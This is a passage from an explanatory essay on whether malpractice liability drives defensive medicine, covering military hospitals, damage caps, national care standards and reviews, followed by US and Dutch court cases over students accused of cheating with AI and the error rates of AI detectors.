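This fits Currie and MacLeod's model if, for borderline mothers, a caesarean is more likely to go wrong than waiting. Extra fees probably don't explain the increase, since military doctors are more likely than other doctors to be on a salary.

### Omission and commission

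Liability led to more care in one study and fewer operations in the other. Gruber attributes the difference to which mistake the doctor fears. An error of omission is harm from failing to do something, such as not ordering the scan that would have revealed a tumor. An error of commission is harm from doing something, such as injuring a patient in an unnecessary operation. Ordering a scan seldom injures anybody and mostly protects the doctor against blame for an omission. Surgery can injure the patient directly, and when doctors worry about that, Gruber said in remarks quoted by MD+DI, "defensive medicine can lead to [less] treatment of patients".

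The explanation is plausible, but it came after the results. Obstetricians can also make a serious mistake by waiting too long to operate, and if Frakes and Gruber had found fewer caesareans under immunity, that mistake would have explained the finding just as well. A stronger test would first establish which mistake leads to more or costlier lawsuits for a particular treatment, and then predict how immunity would change its use.

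If the explanation is right, fear of lawsuits should make schools and employers do more things that take few resources and are unlikely to injure anybody, and fewer things that could get them sued. A university might open more investigations into suspected cheating with chatbots, keep more records and expel fewer students. It would then look stricter or more lenient depending on whether one counted only investigations or only expulsions.

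### Is military medicine typical?

NBER reports two cautions from the 2019 study. Military doctors are more likely to receive a salary, while many civilian doctors earn more when they provide more care, so liability may affect the two groups differently. Active-duty service members are also healthier than the general population, and it is unclear whether healthier patients are more or less likely to receive defensive care.

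Researchers disagree about whether military hospitals are better or worse than civilian ones. *Public and Private Options in Practice* (Frakes, Gruber and Justicz, 2023) found that births outside military bases involved slightly more intensive care and had notably better outcomes. *In Defense of Direct Care*, a broader comparison of inpatients from 2016 to 2018, favored military hospitals. For example, it found 27 deaths per 1,000 heart failure admissions in military hospitals and 32.3 in local civilian ones, according to Marine Corps Times' *Moving more military patients out of MTFs could cause them ‘significant harm’*.

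This disagreement has a limited effect on the estimate of immunity's effect, because difference-in-differences removes anything about a hospital that affects active-duty patients and dependents equally. Anything that affects only one group can still bias the estimate. For example, a military hospital might send soldiers home early because their unit's medics can look after them. Active-duty patients would then use fewer resources there for reasons unrelated to lawsuits, and the method would wrongly attribute the difference to immunity. Closures do not solve this problem, because a soldier who moves to a civilian hospital gains the right to sue and loses the early discharge at the same time.

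The study could instead understate the effect of immunity. A military doctor who treats many patients who cannot sue may get used to ordering fewer tests and order fewer for dependents as well, which would shrink the gap between the two groups.

### Did closures change who was treated?

When a hospital closes, patients with minor problems may put off care, so those who still go to hospital are sicker on average. If active-duty patients put off care more than dependents did, their average treatment would become more intensive even if doctors treated similar cases the same way as before.

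To check for this, Frakes and Gruber studied conditions for which at least a fifth of admissions were at weekends, since patients often cannot postpone treatment for these. The effect remained but was smaller. It was only 1.6 percent when they compared patients of the same doctor and also allowed for the choice of hospital. They also used patients' recorded traits to predict how much care each would need. In military hospitals, active-duty patients' predicted needs were slightly higher relative to dependents', so the recorded traits do not explain why they received less care. The predictions cannot account for anything missing from the records, such as how ill a patient looked on arrival.

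One set of figures is hard to reconcile with a 5 percent effect. After a closure, the share of active-duty patients using any military hospital fell by about 13 percentage points, yet active-duty patients' care overall became 3 to 4 percent more intensive relative to dependents'. If the increase came only from the 13 in 100 who switched, they must have received roughly a quarter more care on average. Either the right to sue affected those patients' care far more than other patients', or closures changed something else, perhaps which patients went to hospital at all. This is a good reason to trust the direction of the result more than its size.

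### Could the study have detected harm?

The finding of no measurable harm depends on a few outcomes, most of them rare. In 0.47% of stays the patient died within 90 days, and in 0.84% within a year. About 4% of stays led to an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days, and 1.5% involved a recorded safety incident.

The estimates could have missed some harm to patients. As a rough calculation, if the 2.45 million stays were divided equally among the four groups of patients, chance alone could shift the estimated effect on 90-day deaths by about 0.034 per 100 stays in either direction. That is 7 percent of the death rate, or about 200 deaths among some 600,000 patients who could not sue. The real margin was probably wider, because the groups were unequal and adjusting for patients' choice of hospital makes an estimate less precise. Unplanned returns to hospital are more common, so their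 estimate is more precise, with a margin of about 2.5 percent on the same assumptions.

A 5 percent reduction in care would probably not increase deaths by as much as 7 percent even if some of the missing care was useful. The study is therefore good evidence against a large increase in deaths but weak evidence against a small one. NBER also calls the results on patients' health "not dispositive".

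These measures can also miss harm that appears later. Testing fell the most, and a missed diagnosis can take years to cause harm. A young soldier whose cancer a scan would have caught might still be alive a year later, and none of the measures would record the delayed diagnosis. They also leave out pain and lasting disability. Some of the tests that doctors ordered under threat of a lawsuit may have helped patients a little, in which case calling all of them defensive medicine overstates the waste.

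## What happened when US states limited malpractice suits

Few civilian doctors have the legal protection that military doctors have when they treat soldiers, but state legislatures have repeatedly made civilian doctors harder to sue. Most of these laws came in three waves, in the mid-1970s, the mid-1980s and the early 2000s, when malpractice insurance had become scarce or expensive. Because only some states passed them, economists can compare how care changed over the same years in states with and without the new laws. This is called a natural experiment because the differences between states were not created for research.

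Legislatures do not choose at random whether to limit lawsuits, which weakens comparisons between states. A state that limits them during an insurance crisis may differ from its neighbors in other ways. It may also pass several limits at once, which makes it hard to tell which one had an effect.

### Caps on damages

The best-known caps limit compensation for pain and suffering, which accounts for more than half of a typical malpractice award, according to Frakes and Jena (2015) in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Healthcare Quality?* Suppose a jury awards a retired patient $50,000 for medical bills and $600,000 for suffering. A $250,000 cap on the suffering portion cuts the total to $300,000. A lawyer working for a third of the award would earn $100,000 instead of about $217,000, and might turn the case down. Frakes and Jena cite an estimate by Paik and colleagues that claims fell by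 roughly 29 percent after states adopted caps, although results vary widely between studies. Insurers usually pay the award and rarely base a doctor's premium on that doctor's own record, so caps affect doctors mainly by making suits less likely.

The best-known evidence that caps on damages reduce defensive medicine comes from *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996). The study covered patients on Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, who were treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 or 1990. Where states had directly reduced doctors' liability, for example by capping damages, spending on these patients fell by 5 to 9 percent. Deaths and complications hardly changed, so the care that was cut had apparently done little good. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine Revisited*, a Cato Institute research brief, puts the effect at 4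 to 5 percent after including Kessler and McClellan's 2002 follow-up work.

Medicare changed how it paid hospitals in 1984, the first year in these data, which complicates the result. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on costs, at first found that caps on malpractice damages reduced Medicare's hospital spending by 5.2 percent. When it accounted for hospital prices before the change, the estimate fell to 1.6 percent, small enough to be due to chance, according to *Damage Caps and Defensive Medicine* (Moghtaderi, Farmer and Black, 2017).

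In 2003, Texas adopted a strict cap on damages along with other limits on lawsuits. Paik, Black and colleagues, in *Will Tort Reform Bend the Cost Curve?*, compared Medicare spending in Texas counties where malpractice claims had been common with spending in counties where they had been rare. If fear of lawsuits had been inflating costs, spending should have fallen most where claims had been common, but it did not. Courtemanche and Garuccio also cite a study that found no detectable change in the medical claims Texas health insurers paid.

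Moghtaderi and colleagues then looked at individual patients, using a 5 percent sample of Medicare records that covered about 2 million people a year from 1999 to 2011. Nine states adopted caps between 2002 and 2005, while 20 had no cap at any point in the study. The researchers compared patients living in the same postal area before and after the cap, adjusting for age and illness.

| Outcome | Estimated change after a cap |
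|---|---|
| Cardiac stress tests | Up about 4% to 6% |
| CT and MRI scans | Up about 4% to 6% in most versions of the analysis |
| Spending on laboratory tests and radiology | Up about 4% to 5% |
| Heart catheterization, stents and bypass surgery | Down about 4% to 6%, but not always distinguishable from no change |
| Medicare spending on doctors' services | Up about 2% to 4% |
| Medicare spending on hospital services | No consistent change |
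| Deaths | No detectable change |

Testing therefore rose when doctors had less to fear, the opposite of what defensive medicine would predict and of what happened to soldiers in military hospitals. Moghtaderi and colleagues found a possible explanation by following heart patients step by step. A doctor who suspects a blocked artery can order a stress test, which records the heart under exertion, or a catheterization, which involves threading a tube into the heart. After a cap, the share of patients who had some kind of test stayed the same, but more of them began with the stress test. Fewer went on to a catheterization, and fewer of those tested ended up with a stent or bypass. Doctors who worry less about missing a diagnosis may be more willing to accept a slightly uncertain result and stop there. The researchers arrived at this explanation after seeing a surprising result, so it needs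 to be tested separately.

Caps can also raise spending by reducing avoidance. A surgeon who no longer fears a ruinous suit may accept riskier patients or stay in a state that other surgeons are leaving. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that some studies found that caps increased the number of doctors and others did not. The most persuasive result comes from Pesko and colleagues, who found more doctors in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits and no change in specialties with a low risk. If a booming economy had attracted the doctors, both groups should have grown.

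Caps may also have harmed patients. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that caps were associated with higher rates of preventable mishaps in hospitals. Their evidence came from five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005, according to Public Citizen's *The relationship between medical-malpractice caps, patient safety, and tort law*. Deaths did not increase. Relias Media, which publishes news for hospital risk managers, suggested that clinicians relax when they know an error will have limited consequences. Frakes and Jena, who used other measures of quality and a longer period, found that caps made almost no difference. Deaths are rare and have many causes, so most studies of caps would probably miss a modest increase in injuries. The claim that doctors could drop the extra care without harming patients is therefore less certain than it looked in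 1996.

### Changing what courts expect

A cap on damages limits how much a doctor can owe for falling below the standard of care, but it doesn't change the standard. Frakes and Jena compare a cap to a smaller fine for speeding and a new standard to a new speed limit.

American courts usually judge doctors by what other doctors customarily do. *The Surprising Relevance of Medical Malpractice Law* (Frakes 2015) argued that this is why caps on damages do so little. Doctors who already follow custom have no reason to change when the penalty for departing from it falls. Their fees have already led them to treat nearly everybody who might benefit. Fear of lawsuits can therefore add only relatively healthy patients, for whom the risks of treatment weigh more heavily and may even deter a worried doctor.

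If this is right, liability should matter more where doctors earn less from providing more care. Frakes tested this with health maintenance organizations (HMOs), insurance plans that try to limit the volume of care, and found that caps had a stronger effect on spending where more people belonged to HMOs. The size of a law's effect can therefore depend on the other pressures on the people it governs.

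During the second half of the twentieth century, most states abandoned "locality rules", under which courts compared doctors only with others in the same area, and adopted a national standard. The change could push doctors in areas with unusual habits to use a treatment more or less often. *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (Frakes, 2013) found that the gap between state and national rates of various treatments and tests shrank by 30 to 50 percent after the change. For example, if a state had performed an operation on 30 patients in 100 and the country as a whole on 20, the state's rate would have fallen to between 25 and 27.

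Frakes and Jena studied whether the quality of care also changed. They used hospital records from 1977 to 2005, when about 16 states switched to national standards. They separated states where care was initially worse than the national average from states where it was better. The table shows the logarithmic estimates from their 2015 draft as percentages, and a decrease means better care.

| Measure | States that began with worse care | States that began with better care |
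|---|---|---|
| Hospital deaths from selected serious conditions, such as heart attacks | Down 7% | Up 9% |
| Hospital stays that good earlier care should have prevented | Down 37% | No change |
| Severe tearing during childbirth | Down 27% | Down 8% |
| Other preventable complications of childbirth | Down 34% | Up 3% |

Care improved substantially where courts began to expect more of doctors. Where the new standard allowed worse care than before, the published paper, Frakes and Jena (2016), found no evidence that care deteriorated, though the estimate for deaths points in that direction. Some of the improvement may be illusory, since a state with unusually bad figures in its first years will often look better later regardless of its law. Frakes and Jena partly accounted for this by allowing each state its own trend over time. The estimates for the worse-performing states then stayed about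 as large for three of the four measures and became somewhat smaller for avoidable hospital stays, but those for deaths and tearing became too imprecise to rule out chance.

Texas in 2003, and Georgia and South Carolina in 2005, protected emergency doctors from malpractice liability unless they were grossly negligent. UCLA Health's *Laws that protect physicians from malpractice lawsuits may not change the way they practice* explains that a patient must prove the doctor consciously disregarded the need for reasonable care, knowing that serious injury was likely. Lawyers described the protection as "virtual immunity". All three states also capped damages in the same years, according to Moghtaderi and colleagues' list of caps, so emergency doctors gained both protections at once.

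If fear of lawsuits had been behind many emergency scans, limiting the suits should have reduced scanning. *The Effect of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care* (Waxman, Greenberg and colleagues, 2014) used Medicare records from 1997 to 2011 to compare three states that limited malpractice suits with their neighbors. The data covered 3,868,110 visits to 1,166 hospitals, including hospitals in 10 neighboring states, according to MDedge, a medical news service. The study checked each of the three states for reductions in CT and MRI scans, charges per visit and hospital admissions, and found none in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception was charges in Georgia, which fell by 3.6 percent, with a plausible range of 0.9 to 6.2 percent. One positive result in nine is weak evidence, since chance sometimes produces one.

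A study this large should have detected a substantial fall in scanning, at least among Medicare patients. As a possible explanation, Waxman and colleagues pointed to the emergency department, where doctors know little about their patients and have a scanner nearby, so ordering a scan may be the easiest course whether or not anyone might sue. In RAND's *Making It More Difficult to Sue Physicians for Malpractice May Not Reduce 'Defensive Medicine'* (2014), Waxman said that doctors attribute unnecessary tests strictly to fear of lawsuits but that "the story is more complicated".

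The emergency-room result also fits the pattern in the national-standard data, where doctors did more when courts expected more of them but did not do noticeably less when courts expected less. Habits formed under the old rule, and equipment hospitals bought while it was in force, may outlast it. If schools behave the same way, a rule that spells out how to respond to a deepfake would change their conduct more than raising the cap on damages would, and relaxing the rule later might not reverse the change.

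Estimates of how much reform could save reflect the same dispute. In 2010 the Republican congressman Tom Price attributed 26 percent of American health spending, about $650 billion a year, to defensive medicine. According to Frakes, the Congressional Budget Office had predicted a few months earlier that a national package of caps and similar limits would reduce defensive care enough to lower medical costs by only 0.3 percent. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Price's covers all defensive medicine and the package would leave most liability in place.

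### Safe harbors and early settlement

Few states have created safe harbors for doctors who follow approved guidelines, so the nearest available evidence on their effects comes from national standards. Frakes proposed going further and making clinical guidelines the standard of care. Suppose that doctors customarily perform bypass surgery on some heart patients, although the best evidence shows that the risks outweigh the benefits. Under the present system, custom protects surgeons who operate. If courts followed the evidence instead, surgeons who operated would risk being sued, and some would stop.

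A safe harbor would have a weaker effect than this, because it would protect surgeons who decline to operate without threatening those who still do. The emergency department results suggest that protection alone may change little. But the laws there gave doctors no instructions, whereas a guideline specifies exactly what is enough. It therefore removes what Craswell and Calfee call uncertainty about the standard, which is one reason people do more than the law requires.

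Other reforms try to make disputes shorter and less hostile. Under a communication-and-resolution program, a hospital promptly investigates an injury, tells the patient what went wrong and, if the care was poor, apologizes and offers compensation before anybody sues. The case for these programs rests partly on evidence about why doctors practice defensively. *How Liability Law Affects Medical Productivity* (Kessler and McClellan, 2002) found that defensive practices depend on the time and conflict involved in defending a claim, as well as on the money. It also found that malpractice pressure affects tests more than treatments.

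Kessler and McClellan used such estimates to predict the effects of untried reforms. Resolving every claim six months sooner would cut hospital costs for elderly heart patients by 2.8 percent, according to NBER's *Liability Law Changes Raise Medical Productivity*. Reducing the burden of legal defense by a quarter, perhaps through no-fault insurance, would cut the intensity of their treatment by about 6.2 percent. They estimated that neither change would harm patients. These forecasts cover one group of patients and assume that old relationships between claims and care would hold under a new system.

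Direct evaluations are much weaker. *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims against doctors*, a literature review, found 18 studies of ways to reduce complaints and claims, five of them about communication-and-resolution programs. Fourteen of the 18 compared figures from before and after a program began, with no comparison group. If a hospital's claims fall by a third in years when claims are falling everywhere, this method will make the program look responsible for the whole decline. Most of the studies also counted claims or complaints, which shows whether patients sued or complained less but not whether doctors practiced less defensively. The evidence in obstetrics is also weak. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* searched 2,729 references for evaluations of liability programs and found 14 that qualified,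 most of them with small samples.

### Two reviews and two readings of "no effect"

*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies of whether greater liability improves care. The studies differed too much to combine into a single estimate, so the review tallied their results instead.

| Outcome | Studies | Found no association | Found some evidence of one |
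|---|---|---|---|
| Results of obstetric care, such as birth injuries | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable hospital stays | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as safety incidents and patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

The review concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care. That is a fair summary of the count of studies, but such a count can mislead when effects are small. If liability prevented a few deaths and each study had a one-in-four chance of detecting the effect, about 15 of 20 studies would find nothing, which is how many did. The evidence against a large benefit is therefore strong, but the evidence against a small one is much weaker.

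In *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, an editorial published alongside the review, Sage and Underhill called the analysis convincing but argued that it might have understated the effect of liability. The review pooled subtle changes in state law with quite different measures, such as the number of claims and the price of insurance. A minor legal change that few doctors notice will probably have no effect, and a review that gives it the same weight as a major one will tend to find no effect.

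Sage and Underhill also questioned the direction of cause and effect in 21 of the 37 studies, which measured liability by the number or cost of claims or the cost of insurance. Careless doctors attract more claims, so if fear of claims also makes doctors more careful, the two effects offset each other in the data and liability appears to make no difference. Studies of changes in the law largely avoid this problem, because legislatures do not pass caps in response to an individual doctor's carelessness.

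In the newest review, Courtemanche and Garuccio interpret uncertain results the other way. They collected more than 100 findings on reform and treated a mixture of reductions and null results as a sign that a reform works in at least some cases. They therefore concluded that caps reduce claims, total spending and the use of most services without harming patients. They found no clear pattern for tests, and for obstetric procedures ten findings showed a decrease, ten an increase and 30 no effect. They took the absence of harm as proof that some of the care patients no longer received had been defensive. A grant from the Kentucky Hospital Association supported the work, and hospitals have an interest in limiting malpractice suits, though Courtemanche and Garuccio state that the views are their own.

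Courtemanche and Garuccio also identified a technical flaw in much of this research. States adopted reforms in different years, and the standard method partly uses states that reformed early as a comparison for those that reformed later. This distorts the comparison if a reform's effect grows over time, and few of the older studies correct for it. Moghtaderi and colleagues' main comparison is less vulnerable because it used states that had no cap at any point during the study.

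### Why doctors report more fear than the laws can explain

Studdert and colleagues (2005) surveyed 824 Pennsylvania doctors in high-risk specialties during an insurance crisis, and more than 90 percent reported practicing defensive medicine. When describing their most recent defensive act, 43 percent said they had ordered a scan that the patient did not need. In addition, 42 percent said they had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for example by giving up operations prone to complications.

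The survey and the natural experiments seem to conflict largely because they measured different things. The survey counted doctors who practice defensively at all, while the experiments measured how much care changed. If 93 percent of doctors each provided one defensive service in every 20, nearly all doctors would practice defensively, but defensive medicine would make up less than 5 percent of care. Frakes and Gruber estimated a reduction close to that for patients who could not sue.

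The experiments also measured the effect of only small changes in the law. Doctors can still be sued under a cap, so a doctor who dreads being sued might answer a survey truthfully and still order the same scans after a cap. Even the emergency-room laws, which made doctors very unlikely to lose a lawsuit, still let patients complain to the hospital or the medical board.

Doctors' own reports of defensive medicine are also biased. A doctor may order a scan because it pays, the patient wants it, colleagues would do the same and a lawsuit is possible, and fear of a lawsuit is the most comfortable of these motives to admit. Defensive habits can also become custom, which courts then treat as the standard of care. A doctor can then order the scan out of routine but remember it as a precaution against being sued.

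Changes in malpractice law may also fail to reassure doctors. Carrier and colleagues (2010) compared doctors across states and found that they worried a great deal even where premiums and other measures indicated little risk. Doctors in states with common reforms were only modestly less worried than doctors elsewhere. Sage and Underhill, who cite this work, attribute this to the sources of doctors' beliefs, including rumors, anecdotes at social gatherings and campaigns by interest groups. However, Kessler and McClellan found in one study that reforms eased the pressure doctors felt, so changing the law can sometimes reduce fear.

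Fear of lawsuits may shape doctors' behavior even when it does not reflect the law. In a later study, Carrier and colleagues (2013) found that office doctors who worried more about malpractice ordered more aggressive tests, but saw no sign that reforms in a doctor's state were related to testing. Worried doctors may be cautious people who would order extra tests under any law, so the study does not prove that fear caused the testing. But the findings mean that a state's laws are a poor guide to how much its doctors fear lawsuits or how they will behave.

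## Students who sue after being accused of cheating with AI

Lawsuits over AI cheating are too new for the kind of comparison economists have made between doctors in different states. The *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026), maintained by GradPilot, a company that helps students with their essays, lists only six in the United States, the earliest from September 2024. But the court records describe what a school knew, what it did, and why a judge approved or objected. They give a fair idea of how exposed schools are to liability, though not of how much schools fear it.

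### Adelphi University

In November 2024, Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi, a private university in New York, submitted an essay for a world history course. Newby has autism, and a tutor from a university support program had helped him. His professor, Micah Oelze, ran the essay through Turnitin, software that checks student work for copying and estimates how much of it AI wrote. The score was 100 percent, which is the share of the text classified as AI-generated, not the probability that the classification was correct. Oelze gave the essay a zero and reported Newby for using Grammarly, a writing assistant that corrects grammar and can also generate text. Newby denied using AI to write it. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, ZeroGPT and Grammarly's own, and both estimated a 0 percent chance that AI wrote it.

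Newby sent these results to Michael Lacombe, the university's academic integrity officer. On December 3, Lacombe notified him that his professor had found him responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The next day Oelze emailed Newby that he had expected Lacombe's team to reach its own decision, but that the system seemed to treat students as responsible unless they objected a second time. He encouraged Newby to object. Newby appealed, and two days later Lacombe rejected the appeal, writing that a group of faculty had found the evidence sufficient.

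Orion Newby's penalty was light, and Adelphi classed it as "nondisciplinary", according to Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026). But his parents hired a lawyer because a second offense could have led to expulsion, CBS News reported in *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins*.

Newby sued under Article 78, a New York procedure for challenging the decisions of public bodies and some private ones. The judge decides only whether the university had a sound basis for its decision and substantially followed its own rules. Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, ruled against Adelphi on both points. Oelze's email had undermined the accusation. Adelphi's code of conduct promised accused students an advisor of their choice, but Newby had not had one. Lacombe had not considered the two contrary detector results. He had also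 decided both the case and the appeal, which left Newby without a meaningful appeal. Adelphi argued that a separate academic integrity code applied, but the judge found nothing in the code of conduct that exempted plagiarism cases.

Marber annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to expunge Newby's record, but did not award the tuition refund Newby had also requested. The court ruled that Adelphi had no valid basis for concluding that Newby used AI. CBS News reported that the court had found he did not use it, which goes further than the ruling. Marber did not rule on whether Turnitin works.

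Some of the reasoning is debatable. Oelze's email complained about the process, and he could have written it while believing that AI had produced the essay. The contrary detector results were also weak evidence, since a family that tries enough free detectors may find one that labels almost any essay human-written. The case against Adelphi's procedure is much stronger, because an officer who ignores a student's evidence cannot know whether it is weak.

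### Hingham High School

In late 2023, two students at Hingham High School, a public school in Massachusetts, submitted a script for a documentary about the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar. Turnitin flagged parts of it as AI-generated, and their history teacher, Susan Petrie, looked for other evidence. The document's revision history showed that one of the students, whom the court calls RNH, had spent about 52 minutes in it, while other students had spent seven to nine hours on theirs. Large portions of the script had been copied and pasted. The footnotes cited nonexistent books, including one by "Jane Doe". RNH admitted to the head of the department that he had pasted in text from Grammarly.

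The school gave RNH a Saturday detention and a zero on two of the project's six parts, and let him start again alone on a new topic. He finished the year with a C-plus in history. Petrie calculated that he would have earned a B-minus if she had graded the disallowed work on its quality. His parents sued in September 2024. They asked a federal court for a preliminary injunction, an order issued before trial, that would erase the detention and raise the grade to a B in time for his college applications.

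Levenson (2024), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, denied the parents' motion. The parents relied on the constitutional right to due process, which public schools must respect. Under the Supreme Court's 1975 decision in *Goss v. Lopez*, a school that suspends a student for up to ten days must explain the accusation and let the student respond. Hingham had shown RNH the evidence, questioned him several times over two days and met his parents, even though his penalty was milder than suspension. The parents also argued that the punishment itself was unconstitutional, but they had to show official conduct that "shocks the conscience", and Levenson saw no wrongdoing at all.

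The parents' most distinctive argument was that Hingham had no AI policy when RNH did the project, as Education Week (2024) reported. The handbook's single paragraph on academic integrity did not mention AI, though nobody claimed that RNH had consulted the handbook's definitions while doing the project. Levenson answered that the paragraph banned plagiarism and the "unauthorized use of technology", that RNH had attended a lesson on AI in his English class, and that schools may punish misconduct that no rule specifically forbids.

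Levenson accepted that the harm might be irreparable, since no later ruling could make a college admit RNH, but denied the injunction because the parents were unlikely to win. Meyer (2024) reports in *Judge denies motion for preliminary injunction in AI case involving Hingham student* that the family's lawyer said the case would continue.

Hingham may still have made a concession under legal pressure. It rejected RNH for the National Honor Society in March 2024. By June his parents were bringing a lawyer to meetings. In September, the month they sued, the school allowed him to reapply, and it admitted him in October. But the school let him reapply just after it finished investigating his parents' complaint that staff had bullied him, so the threat of a lawsuit is only one possible explanation.

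### Other suits

The University of Minnesota expelled Haishan Yang, a third-year doctoral student, over an August 2024 exam that allowed notes but banned AI. One grader put the exam questions into an AI program and found the output comparable to Yang's answers. After a formal hearing where Yang had an advocate and could cross-examine witnesses, the panel unanimously found that he had more likely than not used AI. According to Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, the panel relied on the graders' judgment, irrelevant sources, missing citations and inconsistencies in Yang's testimony, not on AI detectors.

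The State of Minnesota's *Haishan Yang v. University of Minnesota* lists four suits that Yang filed between December 2024 and March 2025. A federal judge dismissed one of them in October 2025, ruling that the hearing had been fair and that Yang should have used his remedies under state law before suing over the procedure, according to LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case*. The state appeals court then upheld the expulsion because substantial evidence supported it.

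A match between a student's answers and a chatbot's is weaker evidence of cheating than it sounds, because good answers to the same question tend to resemble each other. The grader also needs to know how closely honest students' answers match the chatbot's. A University of Michigan student is challenging a similar comparison. According to GradPilot, she alleges that her instructor gave an AI program the student's own outline and then treated the similar result as proof. Michigan put her on probation and made her write a 1,000-word reflective essay. She says that her writing style reflects anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder, and she has sued for disability discrimination and denial of due process, according to Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026).

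Yale suspended Thierry Rignol, an executive MBA student, for a year. Crowell & Moring's *Ivy League Lawsuit Centers on Alleged Impermissible Use of AI in Academia* reports that, according to his complaint, Yale had flagged his final exam with the AI detector GPTZero. But Yale first suspended him for "not being forthcoming". eDiscovery Today's *Yale AI-Cheating Dispute* (2026) reports that Rignol asked to wait until the next week to bring in his laptop for inspection, and the suspension letter arrived that evening. Yale later ruled that he had broken the exam rules and gave him an F. A university that doubts it could defend a detector score in court has a reason to punish a lack of cooperation instead, because that is easier to prove. Whether Yale reasoned this way is unknown.

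Rignol, a Yale MBA student, sued the university for breach of contract, discrimination and emotional distress. In May 2025 the judge refused to reinstate him because he had not shown irreparable harm, according to the ruling quoted in Libertarian Guide's *No Preliminary Injunction for Yale MBA Student Suing Over Discipline*. Her decision did not settle whether Yale was right. In November 2025 she paused the exchange of evidence while she considered Yale's request to dismiss the case, according to Law360's *Rignol v. Yale University et al* (2025). By August 2026 the docket had 125 entries.

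| Institution | Penalty | Latest known ruling | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adelphi | Zero on an essay, plagiarism workshop | Finding annulled, January 2026 | Student won |
| Hingham | Zeros on two parts of a project, detention | Injunction refused, November 2024 | No final ruling known |
| Minnesota | Expulsion | Expulsion upheld, February 2026 | Some of Yang's other suits still open in February 2026 |
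| Yale | One-year suspension, F | Exchange of evidence paused, November 2025 | Still in court in August 2026 |
| Michigan | Probation, reflective essay | Request to sue anonymously refused, July 2026 | Undecided in July 2026 |

A father filed the sixth suit on GradPilot's list against the Palo Alto school district in May 2026, after Turnitin scored his son's essay on *The Crucible* as 76 percent AI-generated. He alleges that the software flagged boys in the class far more often than girls. A court that took up this claim would have to examine the detector's results and not only the hearing.

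### Do courts leave the judgment alone?

Neither Marber nor the Minnesota appeals court decided whether the student had cheated. Both reviewed the evidence, but they asked whether the university had enough reason to think so, a test that most institutions with some evidence will pass. GradPilot concludes from these cases that students win because of poor procedure, never because a court finds the accusation false. One American victory is not enough to establish a pattern, and Marber's first ground was that the accusation had no valid basis.

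In the summer of 2026, the Council of State, the highest Dutch court for education cases, cleared a marketing student at the University of Groningen of fraud. He had asked ChatGPT to reorganize the reference list of his thesis, and it introduced errors. He admitted this and showed that an earlier version of the list was clean. The examiners still found fraud because the main text cited three sources that were missing from the list, and they assumed AI had invented them. The judge searched online and found a matching source for all three. Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026), which reports the case, notes that education judges rarely check facts themselves. The court was less lenient in two other rulings that summer, including one on a student from Rotterdam, according to Erasmus Magazine's *AI in thesis is not always fraud, rules highest education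 court*.

The judge in the Groningen case could check the accusation in minutes by finding out whether a cited book existed. Nobody can check in the same way whether a paragraph sounds like a chatbot. An institution that accuses a student of inventing sources is therefore legally safer if it has confirmed that they do not exist than if it has only assumed so. *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master's programme* (Ali, 2026) reports that a Dubai court upheld a master's student's dismissal over an AI-written thesis with fabricated references.

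The severity of the penalty did not predict the outcome in the American cases. Minnesota's expulsion survived in court, but Adelphi's workshop penalty did not. Each institution's promises mattered more. Adelphi lost partly because its code guaranteed an advisor and an appeal. Hingham offered no formal appeal, and Levenson saw nothing unconstitutional in that. A private university that thought only about lawsuits might therefore delete rights from its student code, since a court cannot enforce a promise it never made. Public institutions have less room to do this because the Constitution sets minimum protections for students.

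### How often detectors are wrong

Accusing students based only on a detector is risky because even a small error rate affects many innocent students. Suppose 100 of 1,000 students use a chatbot to write an essay, and a detector catches 80 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest students, 9 of the 89 students accused are innocent. If it wrongly flags 5 percent, 45 of the 125 accused are innocent.

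For some groups the error rate may be much higher. GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuit Myths* cites a Stanford study in which detectors classified 61 percent of essays by non-native English speakers as AI-generated. At that rate, if 10 of 100 such students cheated, a detector that caught all 10 would also accuse about 55 of the other 90. GradPilot also describes a case in which a detector was advertised as 98 percent accurate but the Federal Trade Commission put its accuracy at about 53 percent. GradPilot has an interest in discrediting detectors, and one product's results are weak evidence of how accurate another is.

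Other evidence can make up for a weak detector score. In the example with a 5 percent error rate, suppose 90 percent of the cheaters pasted in large blocks of text and 5 percent of honest students did. Of the 125 accused, 72 cheaters and about 2 innocent students would have a suspicious revision history, so a school that required both a detector flag and a suspicious history would be right 97 percent of the time. The calculation assumes that the detector is no more likely to flag honest students who paste than other honest students. A revision history can also clear a student. In 2023 a student at the University of California, Davis, used one to refute an accusation based on GPTZero, according to GradPilot.

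### How institutions responded

Several universities have stopped using AI detectors or now give them less weight. GradPilot names Vanderbilt (in 2023), Waterloo in Canada, Michigan State and Yale, and says that universities often cited false accusations and bias against non-native English writers. Under Michigan State's guidance, a score should never be the only basis for a finding. Vanderbilt acted about a year before the first suit on GradPilot's list, so those suits cannot have caused its decision, although worry about future ones might have contributed.

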